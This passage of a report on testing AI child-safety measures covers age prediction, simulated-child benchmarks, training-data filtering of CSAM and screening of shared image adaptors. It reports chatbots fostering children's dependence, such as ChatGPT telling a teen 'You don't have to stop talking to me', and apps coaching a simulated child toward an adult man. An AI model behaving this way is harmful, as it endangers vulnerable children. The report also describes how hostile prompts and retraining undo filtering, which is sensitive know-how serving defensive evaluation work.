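After launch, developers can learn things that earlier tests could not show, because real users do things that testers didn't think of. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* says the company has studied how harm occurs in its product and now judges tests more by the real risk of a harmful output than by whether a request fits a listed category. OpenAI also runs several sets of tests for high-risk categories involving minors. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) says the video company Runway tests text, image, video and audio before release "to the extent legally permissible" and continues testing afterwards.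 Neither description is detailed enough to show how good the tests are.

Continued testing is most useful when it draws on real incidents. If moderators find that a user got past a filter, the test team should receive a lawful version of the case, work out which safeguards failed, and add similar cases to the regular tests. The team should also ask why earlier tests missed the problem. If those tests never covered that language or kind of misuse, the developer needs to add it. If they did cover it and the chatbot passed, the test requests or the judge may be flawed, and other results that depend on them need checking.

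## Test how chatbots treat users who are children

Developers need to know whether their service recognises a young user and then behaves suitably. They can do most of this testing directly, because the harmful text a chatbot might produce, such as bad advice to a lonely 12-year-old, is usually lawful. Sexual conversation is the main exception, so testers should end such an exchange at the first unsuitable answer.

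### How a service estimates age

A service can ask for a date of birth at sign-up, but children can enter a false one. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company began adding age prediction to ChatGPT in January 2026. A model uses signals such as the topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If it predicts that the user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version launched in August 2026, even if the owner gave an adult's date of birth. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults can leave this version by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

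OpenAI admits there that age prediction is "not perfect", but gives no error rates. The best public figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which, according to Sherwood News, reported that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, in which adults were put in teen mode.

A service can estimate a user's age from a selfie and compare the estimate with a "challenge age", which is often well above the legal minimum. With a challenge age of 25, a service for adults lets in anyone who appears to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for a document. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, continually tests age-estimation software. It counts a false positive when the software judges someone younger than the challenge age to have reached it. Such an error can let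 a child in, unlike a false positive in a content filter.

Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* gives October 2024 results by age band. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the lowest false positive rate in May 2026 at a challenge age of 25.

| People | System | Published error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users under 18 | OpenAI's age prediction | About 12% classed as adults |
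| Children aged 8 to 12 | Yoti's face software, 2024 | 8.3% wrongly accepted |
| Children aged 13 to 16 | Yoti's face software, 2024 | 43% wrongly turned away |
| People too young to pass at a challenge age of 25 | Dermalog's face software, 2026 | 1.7% let through, give or take 1 point |

These systems had different tasks, so the table does not rank them. Yoti's software misjudged the ages of 13- to 16-year-olds by an average of 1.88 years, which makes it hard to place someone in a band only four years wide. A challenge age of 25 leaves a much larger margin for error, but many people aged 18 to 24 will have to show a document.

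### Missed children and misjudged adults

A hypothetical service has 10 million users, a tenth of them under 18. Its age predictor gives every user a score, with higher scores for users who seem younger, and the service treats everyone above a cut-off as a child. In this example, the scores of children and of adults follow bell curves of the same width, with their centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. Lowering the cut-off correctly identifies more children but also treats more adults as children.

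| Children missed | Adults misjudged | Adults' share of the accounts in teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (250,000) | 3.4% (306,000) | 29% |
| 12% (120,000) | 9.3% (833,000) | 49% |
| 5% (50,000) | 20% (1.77 million) | 65% |
| 1% (10,000) | 43% (3.88 million) | 80% |

Only the 12% comes from a real service. The other numbers depend on how well the predictor separates the two groups, and a better predictor could reduce both errors at once.

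Adults whom the service mistakes for children will probably notice and can prove their age by giving up some privacy, but children it mistakes for adults have no reason to complain. This is a good argument for a low cut-off, though a weaker one if millions of adults have to upload a document. Some of the children the service catches will also try the selfie check. If all 880,000 in the 12% row did so, and the check passed 1.7% of them, about 15,000 would get out of teen mode.

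An overall miss rate also does not show which children the service misses. Suppose half of a service's under-18 users are 16 or 17. If it misses 22% of those users and 2% of younger children, its overall miss rate is 12%. The rate would be the same if the service missed 12% at every age, but six times as many younger children would lose protection. Developers should therefore publish the miss rate for each age.

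Measuring an age predictor's error rate is difficult because the developer has to know users' true ages. Children who gave a false date of birth appear in its records as adults, and they are the ones the predictor most needs to find. If the predictor also classified them as adults, a developer that relied on stated ages would count those errors as correct predictions.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT's age prediction from the outside in its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. None of the accounts moved into teen mode, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

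This is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not reliably act on an age stated in conversation. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the predictor, which also uses data on how people use their accounts. The testers were adults with new accounts who together sent about 140 prompts a day, and a good predictor might have correctly classified them as adults. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the predictor's error rates. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked at the launch how well the predictor detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

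### Where the test conversations come from

Expert-written scenarios are useful for testing dangers that experts already understand. In CAREBench, a benchmark by Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, the psychologist who checked the mental health prompts rated 73% of them very realistic and 88% very plausible. But expert review is slow, and experts may not know what children have started asking chatbots this year.

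Recorded incidents can fill some of that gap. Researchers at a workshop of CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, used hazard categories from expert guidelines and AI incident databases to generate test prompts about education. They ran the prompts through three versions of Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that flags unsafe prompts and answers. The models were poor at recognising the unsafe prompts. A developer that puts a general-purpose filter in front of a school chatbot should therefore not assume that it will catch what is unsafe for a pupil. The study tested only whether the filters flagged prompts, so a chatbot behind them might still have answered well.

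For longer conversations, testers need an adult or a language model to play the child. They can give the model a persona with an age, a situation and a goal for the conversation. The model can hold thousands of conversations and, unlike a fixed list of prompts, it can respond to each of the chatbot's answers.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) combines these methods in KIDBench, a benchmark for ages seven to 11. The researchers read public posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described children's questions, then wrote 500 prompts of their own. They also wrote 100 scenarios in which a model plays a child for five turns. A child psychologist and a reviewer trained in psychology checked the material.

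### Knowing the user's age changes the answers

Arif and colleagues gave 13 models the same questions in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with hints in the wording, and with an instruction stating that the user was aged seven to 11. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. With no sign of a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Hints raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67, which brought every model above 3.8.

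Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports a similar effect from KORA, a project that tests AI products for child safety. Every model scored higher when KORA told it the child's age, by 26 points on average. Without the age, the lowest scores included 27% for handling a child's attachment to the chatbot and 28% for mental health.

These results make recognition much more important. The chance of a suitable answer is

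P(suitable) = P(recognised) × P(suitable if recognised) + P(missed) × P(suitable if missed).

If a service recognises 88% of children and gives them suitable answers 95% of the time, but gives the children it misses suitable answers only 60% of the time, children overall get a suitable answer 90.8% of the time. More than half of the unsuitable answers go to the 12% it missed. The 95% and 60% are invented, but a developer can measure both by running the same test with teen protections on and off.

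OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model responds to users under 18 when the protections for them are on. The tests cover sexual content, self-harm, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories. OpenAI warns that the tests use unusually difficult examples and do not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. Because the protections were on, the tests also cannot show how the model responds to a 13-year-old whom ChatGPT takes for an adult.

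Younger children may be harder to serve even when the model has clues to their age. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) simulated children at four stages of development in 1,200 conversations. Leading models did up to 11.5% worse with the youngest group than with a standard comparison.

### Score the whole conversation

A chatbot that answers a single message well can still do badly in a long conversation. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often gave suitable, apparently scripted answers to clear mental health prompts, but missed scattered warning signs and strayed off topic in longer conversations.

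Arif and colleagues had the judge score each answer with the earlier conversation in view. They averaged five qualities, including safe content and emotional support, to get a score Q for each turn. They then fitted a straight line through the scores to measure gradual decline, and calculated the worst fall after the first answer:

peak drop = Q₁ − min(Q₂, Q₃, Q₄, Q₅).

For example, a chatbot that scores 4.6, 4.5, 3.6, 4.4 and 4.5 has a fitted decline of only 0.03 points a turn but a peak drop of 1.0. If the third answer was about self-harm, the peak drop matters far more than the fitted decline.

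Scores fell by as much as 0.959 points in the simulations. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline. The models mostly got worse by refusing in general terms and becoming less supportive, rather than by producing more harmful content. A judge that looked only for forbidden content would have missed most of the decline.

The right scoring rule depends on the danger:

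- **Sexual content.** One sexual or romantic reply should fail the whole conversation, however good the others are.
- **Self-harm.** The judge should check whether the chatbot notices signs spread over several messages, asks about immediate danger, and points to help that exists. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a hotline disconnected since 2023.
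- **Emotional dependence.** A single warm reply is harmless, so the judge has to look for a pattern, such as promising never to leave, encouraging secrecy or discouraging the child from seeing friends.

Emotional dependence seems to be a common weakness. Claude Fable 5, the best model overall in CAREBench, failed 17% of the prompts on it, and GPT-5.5 failed 44%. Each prompt was a single message, so the results show only how a model responds to a child who is already attached to it.

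Many scoring schemes reward a chatbot for sending the child to a trusted adult. In Herlin's analysis, how often a model did this was the best predictor of its overall safety score. But that adult may be the person harming the child. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. Sixteen recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and only 20 explicitly suggested someone who was not involved. A judge that credits any mention of a parent would pass some of the worst answers in the test.

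Pass rates also depend heavily on the judge. In Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, GPT-5.4 as a judge passed 16% of answers, while the other judges passed 33% to 39%. It ranked the answers in much the same order as the others but had a stricter threshold for a pass. Comparisons between models scored by the same judge are therefore more reliable than the pass rates.

### Test the product as a child would meet it

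KORA also tested finished products, using 1,144 conversations with 11 apps popular with children. A model played a child aged either 10 to 12 or 13 to 17. According to KORA, a judge scored each conversation 0, 1 or 2, and 47% failed. Seven apps coached a simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. The project also checked 22 features of each app, such as its settings and sign-up process, and found that the apps looked safer judged by those features than by their conversations.

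The 1,144 conversations are a reasonable amount of data for the overall result, but not for each combination of app, risk and age group. If they were divided evenly among the 11 apps, 26 risks and two age groups, each combination would have two conversations. Under the zero-failure bound, two conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%.

Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT examines one product in more depth. Testers ran a set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and August 2026, then ran it again after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that ChatGPT should include a crisis resource in its responses to 201 of the 390 mental health prompts.

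| Answers to those 201 prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Offered a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the child to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If the prompts were independent, chance would produce a gap of at least three points about half the time, so the fall from 77% to 74% is weak evidence of a real change. Chance would produce a ten-point gap only about one time in 40. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second round, so the new model may have caused some of the changes. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of teen mode from the effect of model changes.

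The 74% is worrying even without the comparison. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures. That standard is hard to prove as well as to meet, since a tester would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 95% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). The same document discloses that the institute behind the tests takes money from some of the companies it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

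ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds, but it did less well on dependence. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Yet ChatGPT's answers to 168 prompts about development and relationships were mostly the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

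The assessment also found no detectable difference between the answers to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. That may be a problem, because in earlier Common Sense Media research reported by PBS, 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. After the launch, answers to the matched mental health prompts were about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth grade.

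The test of parental alerts is harder to interpret. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that a parent's account must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This delay does not explain every missing alert, because some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but it weakens Common Sense Media's conclusion that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations. Repeating the test with accounts linked for a day would be easy and much more informative.

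### Can an adult or a model play a child?

All these results depend on how well the tester imitates a child. Three people judged 100 questions from Arif and colleagues' simulated child, rating 70% as clearly childlike, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as not childlike. Murali and colleagues compared their simulated children with CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of real children's speech. This comparison is a better check than an adult's impression, although children may type to a chatbot quite differently from how they talk to a parent.

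Simulated children also need to behave like real ones, not just sound like them. A simulated child follows its scenario, whereas a real child may get bored, misunderstand an answer or come back every night for a month. KORA acknowledges that it cannot be sure its simulated children talk to AI as real ones do, and that short conversations miss attachments that build slowly. Because no real children take part, simulation can show that a chatbot behaves in ways that could make children dependent, but not how many children become dependent.

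An adult tester posing as a child who knows the warning signs of an eating disorder may describe them more clearly than a frightened 13-year-old would, which makes the chatbot's task easier. But testers looking for failures may push harder than most children do. The simulated failure rate could therefore be too low or too high, so developers should not treat it as the rate among real users.

### Learning from real children

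Asking children to provoke a chatbot into dangerous answers would expose them to the harm the test is meant to prevent. Researchers can instead learn from how children ordinarily use chatbots. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark that was developed from a chatbot in a middle school. Arif and colleagues relied on adults' public accounts of what children ask and used no private data from children, but adults are unlikely to know what a child tells a chatbot in secret.

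AI companies have the best evidence because they hold the conversations. OpenAI already draws some of its under-18 tests from real use. Herlin asks companies to share anonymised data so that independent researchers can study what children ask, when they show distress and how their reliance on AI changes over time. Removing names may not be enough to protect a child who describes a school, a family and an illness in one conversation. It would be safer to let approved researchers analyse the conversations on the company's own systems and take away only totals.

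Researchers could also work directly with children on harmless material, if both the children and their parents agree. The children could write everyday questions, which researchers would compare with those of a simulated child. The children could also explain in their own words what a chatbot told them to do, which would show whether an answer that experts consider safe makes sense to a ten-year-old.

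## Test whether filtering the training data removes the capability

Developers filter CSAM out of training data in the hope that a model that has never seen it cannot produce it. Such a model would need fewer safeguards. Because a model might still combine children with adult sexual content, some developers also try to remove one of the two from the data. The child-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing depictions of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. According to Cretu and colleagues, OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the two organisations' recommendations.

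Researchers can test these ideas lawfully by training models on harmless pictures and controlling exactly what each model sees.

### How developers clean a dataset

Developers can avoid websites known to host CSAM, and can also collect pictures only from approved ones. A list of bad sites misses illegal pictures on ordinary sites, so developers also use hash matching. A cryptographic hash recognises only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is designed to recognise slightly altered copies too. Developers use classifiers to detect new pictures. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a CSAM image classifier in November, with results for different demographic groups and guidance on building the classifier into a child-safety system.

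The best-documented test of these methods on a real dataset is the clean-up of LAION-5B. LAION, a non-profit that publishes data for AI research, had collected 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the public web and filtered them for illegal content before release. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked the filtered dataset using classifiers, both kinds of hash and a search for pictures similar to ones already flagged. He found hundreds of known abuse images, along with previously unknown ones that outside organisations then verified.

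404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION's dataset, which LAION withdrew in December 2023. Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before training on it, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

LAION (2024) then compared the dataset with hashes from the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel. It had hashed the pictures a year earlier for another purpose, so its staff could remove suspect links without opening them.

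| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel's investigation | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION counted 2,236 suspect links, fewer than the sum of the matches, presumably because the lists overlap. At most 1,147 of them matched the two child-protection organisations' lists. Nearly half the links therefore matched only the list from Thiel's investigation, and a developer that relied on the other 16.2 million hashes would have missed them, probably partly because LAION used cryptographic hashes, which don't detect altered copies.

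LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links no longer work. This bound is reasonable for material its partners already knew about, but matching known files cannot set an upper bound on the number of unknown ones.

For the new release, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier rated very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. That is roughly 29,000 entries for every suspect link, but only 1.1% of the dataset. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries, including most of the adult sexual material.

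Thiel could check LAION-5B because it was public, but outsiders can rarely check a company's private data. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained its chatbot on CSAM, but the allegation is unproven.

### Removing children from the data

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Cretu and colleagues tested the effect of removing pictures of children from the training data. They used children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM, with glasses in place of sexual content. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

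The researchers trained image generators from scratch on two datasets, CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million pictures of people). For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on only those that an automatic child detector had not flagged.

The detector caught 93.9% of the children in a sample of CC3M but only 87.3% in a sample of LAION-Face. Another method caught 92.4% in the LAION-Face sample but was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. Cretu and colleagues estimate that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. The LAION-Face estimate is rough because its sample contained only 237 pictures of children, and the true number could plausibly be between 350,000 and 700,000.

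They then asked the models for pictures of children wearing glasses. People recruited online rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, on a scale from −3 to 3, and a rating of 1 or more counted as a success. The table gives the number of requests an offender would need for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Model | Requests needed, CC3M | Requests needed, LAION-Face | Average apparent age, CC3M | Average apparent age, LAION-Face |
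|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, simple prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, optimised prompts | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained further | Baseline + 1 | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Needing 12 requests corresponds to a success rate of about 23%, so someone using the filtered model would fail most of the time but would not have to try for long. Filtering clearly affected the pictures. With simple prompts, raters were 2.4 points less confident that a picture showed a child wearing glasses for CC3M and 2.1 points less for LAION-Face, after adjusting for the pictures' style and quality. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on pictures of children, the gap shrank to 0.9 and 0.4 points. Filtering made no significant difference to models that they adapted to imitate a particular child.

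The change in age makes these results harder to interpret. A 15-year-old is still a child in law, but people can easily disagree about whether someone in a picture is 15 or 18, and a picture counted even if a rater was only slightly confident. The success rates may therefore overstate how well the filtered models could depict someone who was clearly a child. Filtering might also make a model less useful to offenders who want pictures of younger children, though the further training reversed much of the change in age.

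Filtering also had drawbacks. In CC3M, the detector removed about three pictures without a child for every picture with one. Models trained on the filtered data drew older women when asked for a "mother", and the one trained on LAION-Face had more trouble drawing a playground. Detectors with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems but created others.

### What if the filter were perfect?

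A better detector might find more of the children, so Cretu and colleagues also tested what would happen if a filter missed none. To simulate this, they used an existing image generator and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. More than 100 attempts to produce the character by prompting all failed. After further training on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 outputs showed it wearing glasses.

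Complete filtering thus worked against prompts but not against someone who could retrain the model. The protection against prompts may not carry over to children. A model is unlikely to reproduce a new cartoon character's arbitrary design without training on it, but a model trained on images of adults has already learned most of what a child looks like.

Developers could remove all images of people from the training data. Cretu and colleagues describe an earlier image generator whose developers did this and then could not get it to draw a person. This would be a strong safeguard, but few customers want such a generator.

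Removing adult sexual content seems better for most products, since they would lose less than if they could not depict children properly. But sexual content is hard to define precisely enough for a filter, and the evidence on whether removing it works is discouraging. Stability AI trained later versions of Stable Diffusion without the images a classifier scored as most explicit, and researchers still got sexual images from them. The experiment with glasses tested only removing images of children, so it cannot show which choice is safer.

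### Propensity and capability

Some of the children left in Cretu and colleagues' filtered data may have been wearing glasses, so the models may have seen a few examples of the combination that filtering was meant to exclude. Kale and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment with hair colour and glasses. They trained each small model on 4,000 pictures of people with one hair colour and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with a different hair colour and glasses. If a model then produced a picture of someone with the first hair colour and glasses, it had to have combined the two features itself.

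The share of outputs showing a blond person in glasses rose from about 0.1% with 750 pictures of glasses to 1.5% with 1,000. A developer that saw only the 0.1% result might conclude that it had cleaned the data well enough.

These figures measure propensity (what a model tends to do) rather than capability (what a skilled person can get it to do). In a tougher test designed to measure capability, 9% of the outputs showed a person with black hair and glasses after the model had trained on only 64 pictures of glasses, and 27% did after it had trained on 250.

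The two tests used different hair colours, so the difference between their results does not come only from the method. It is still large enough to change what a developer should conclude. At a success rate of 0.1%, someone would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 32 attempts at 9%. A low propensity is weak evidence of a low capability, since the model may have learned the combination without readily producing it.

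The same experiment shows why the percentage removed can be misleading. A filter that started with 4,000 pictures of glasses and removed 98.4% of them would leave 64, enough for the 9% result. A web dataset of two billion pictures might contain 140 million pictures of children, assuming the same share as in CC3M, and removing 99.9% of them would still leave 140,000. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may work but would have to meet a high standard.

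### Is there a safe number of pictures?

Filtering would be easier if developers knew how few pictures a model needs to learn something. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated this for faces and artistic styles in three versions of Stable Diffusion. They compared how well the models imitated celebrities, politicians and artists who appeared in the training data different numbers of times. Recognisable imitation began at roughly 200 to 600 pictures.

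This could matter for victims whose abuse images have circulated widely, because removing known images might stop a model from learning their faces. But the estimate assumes that one person's face is about as easy to learn as another's. Verma and colleagues could not check it directly because they thought training models on different numbers of pictures would cost about $10 million for a single concept. Their threshold also concerns imitating one face or style, and a model may be able to combine two things it has learned separately without any examples of the combination.

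It is also unclear whether the number of harmful pictures matters more than their share of the dataset. Cretu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets because the same detector would miss more images of children. Their model trained on filtered LAION-Face, the larger dataset, produced the stand-in more easily than the one trained on filtered CC3M. But images of children also made up a larger share of the filtered LAION-Face data (about 2%, against 0.6% for CC3M), so either the number or the share could explain the result.

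Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, separated the effect of the number of unsafe images in the training data from the effect of their share. They studied unsafe images in general, such as violence, nudity and self-harm. They trained one model on eight million images and another on one million, with the same 96,000 unsafe images in each dataset. The model trained on the smaller dataset, where the unsafe share was larger, produced more unsafe images (26.2% against 20.6%). When the share was the same, models trained on the two dataset sizes gave similar results.

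This suggests a filter that works on a million pictures may work about as well on eight million. Commercial datasets can be hundreds of times larger, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds at that size.

### What partial filtering still buys

Friedrich and colleagues also measured the benefit of removing unsafe pictures from the training data. All the models below used about eight million pictures, and the researchers assessed the outputs with an automatic classifier.

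| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe outputs, hostile prompts | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Reducing unsafe training data from 5% to zero removed about a third of the unsafe outputs under hostile prompts, with no measurable loss of picture quality. Sexual content and nudity were most affected by the amount of unsafe training data, which is a good reason to filter them first. Results for harmless prompts hardly changed, so a developer that tested only those would have missed the benefit of filtering.

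Even when the researchers removed every training picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, the share of unsafe images across all prompts fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They think the model was combining elements of individually safe pictures into unsafe scenes, much as Kale and colleagues' models combined hair colour and glasses. A text component trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered the share from 16.6% to 9.6%.

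None of these images was meant to represent CSAM, and Friedrich and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about illegal content.

For a hosted model, making each request less likely to succeed gives the other safeguards more chances to stop the user. Suppose the provider notices half of all harmful requests and immediately suspends the account. If 80% of the unnoticed requests succeed, an offender gets an image before suspension 44% of the time. If filtering lowers that success rate to 23%, as in the CC3M experiment, the 44% falls to 19%. An offender who opened several accounts would succeed more often. Cretu and colleagues did not test filtering together with other safeguards.

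The case for filtering is much weaker for an open-weight image generator. Cretu and colleagues conclude that removing images of children from the training data does not protect such a model, because anyone with the files can train it further. Research on language models is more encouraging, with filtering shown to reduce harmful abilities. This may be because restoring dangerous technical knowledge takes more training data than restoring the ability to depict a child, but the image experiments did not test this.

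Developers should remove known CSAM from training data even if the model could generate similar images without it. Someone whose abuse was photographed has good reason to object to a company training a product on the pictures.

### How far the stand-ins carry over

The experiments could overstate how easily a filtered model would produce CSAM. Glasses are a small, common object on a face, while CSAM can involve bodies, poses and pictures with no face at all, so it may be harder for a model to compose. The experiments could also understate the danger, because they used small models, and commercial models are better at combining what they have learned.

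Cretu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing filtered and unfiltered models instead of relying on absolute success rates. That makes their finding about the filter more convincing, but it does not show that the real capability would return after the same number of requests. Both experiments are strong evidence against claiming that filtering has removed a capability, but they cannot show how often a particular commercial model would produce CSAM.

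A developer can make the comparison more relevant by training small versions of its own model with and without its filter. It should choose several harmless pairs, including some that involve the whole body, and test capability as well as propensity. If the filtered version easily combines the items in each pair, the developer has good reason to distrust the filter. If it does not, the result applies only to those pairs, and a larger model or a better method might still succeed.

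The developer should also measure how many images of children or sexual images its filter misses, using a lawful sample labelled by people. It should test the model again after any further training, even if the new data is clean. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

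### Removing material after training

LAION could clean its dataset by deleting links. People with a copy of the old version could compare it with the new one and delete the links missing from the new version, without learning which of the millions of removed links were illegal. A trained model has no list of pictures to delete from, because the training pictures all slightly changed the same parameters.

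Exact removal, after which the deleted pictures have no effect on the model's output, normally requires retraining from scratch. Training the early versions of Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands of hours of processor time, so a developer would be reluctant to retrain each time somebody found another illegal file. If an outsider finds the material, the original developer may also be unwilling to help.

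Deleting the abuse images and retraining the model would remove their influence, but the new model might still generate CSAM by combining what it learned from images of children and from adult sexual content, unless the developer also removed one of those from the training data.

Approximate removal changes the finished model to suppress a concept. Some methods need only a written description of the concept, which helps developers who are not allowed to hold CSAM. But Kale and colleagues warn that the removal is only probable and that hostile prompts can undo it. A developer that tested the removal with ordinary requests would mostly measure the model's propensity, which the removal is most likely to have changed.

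Developers can also plan for removal before training. Kale and colleagues describe experimental designs that keep sensitive material in a separate store, which the developer can later disconnect. The developer would still have to recognise the sensitive pictures to put them there, and the model might become worse at harmless tasks. Some pictures would be hard to sort, such as medical images of children, which a hospital might need but an offender might misuse.

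## Screen shared models without generating images

Some adaptors that offenders share reach public hosting platforms such as Civitai and Hugging Face. The platforms then have to identify adaptors specialised for CSAM without generating images to test them, which would break the law.

Platforms also receive too many uploads for staff to examine each one. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that people trained hundreds of thousands of new adaptors on Civitai in a single month.

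The uploader's description is a poor guide to what an adaptor does. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, collected the descriptions and technical records of 63,288 adaptors on a large platform. Only 21% came with a detailed record of their training. Another 45% had records of little more than the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word. Uploaders can also leave information out or lie to hide what an adaptor does.

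### Lists of known harmful models

The simplest check is to compare file hashes. Once a platform confirms that a model is harmful, it computes a cryptographic hash of the file and blocks any later upload with the same hash. Civitai keeps a list of these hashes and checks its whole collection against it every day. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports Civitai's own figures, which show that by April 2025 it had removed 258 models optimised for making CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload one. People evidently try to upload exact copies, so the list is useful.

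Invoke, which makes software for generating images, checks models against a list that Thorn compiled and has never found a match on its hosted service. Offenders might not be uploading models there, or they might be uploading ones that are not on the list. Invoke cannot see what people do with the open-source version of its software.

Any change to a file, even an innocent one, produces a completely different cryptographic hash, so an adaptor can behave almost identically to a listed one and still not match the list. Perceptual hashes deal with this problem for pictures, but Kale and colleagues say researchers still need to develop hashes that can match slightly modified models.

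Someone also has to find each harmful model before it can go on a list. Kale and colleagues point out that this can mean visiting dark-web sites devoted to child abuse, which is legally risky and distressing.

### How Gaussian probing works

In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn proposed a method that can assess an adaptor nobody has seen before. They call it Gaussian probing because they draw random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

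At each denoising step, every layer of an image generator passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. An adaptor alters these activations, and Gaussian probing looks for a pattern in them:

1. Load the adaptor into its base model.
2. Give the model a sample of random noise, without any written request, and run the usual denoising steps.
3. Record the activations in chosen layers at each step.
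4. Average them over all the steps, then repeat with more samples of noise and average those results too.
5. Pass the final average to a classifier that has learned from adaptors of known types.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ [(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)].

- Δ is the adaptor.
- νⱼ is the jth sample of noise, and m is the number of samples.
- T is the number of denoising steps.
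- Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ) is the set of activations at step t.
- Φ(Δ) is the final average, which the classifier reads.

The researchers used 30 steps and, for two of their three base models, 512 samples. Checking one model with those settings takes roughly as much computing as making 512 pictures, so checking 100,000 uploads would take about as much as making 51 million. eSafety's *Hugging Face* guide notes that the platform already has a partner scan uploaded models for malicious code, but Gaussian probing probably takes much more computing than that scan.

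Measuring activations has an advantage over reading the adaptor's parameters directly. If the adaptor makes only small changes, its effect on the activations is approximately

H(Δ) − H(0) ≈ J × Δ,

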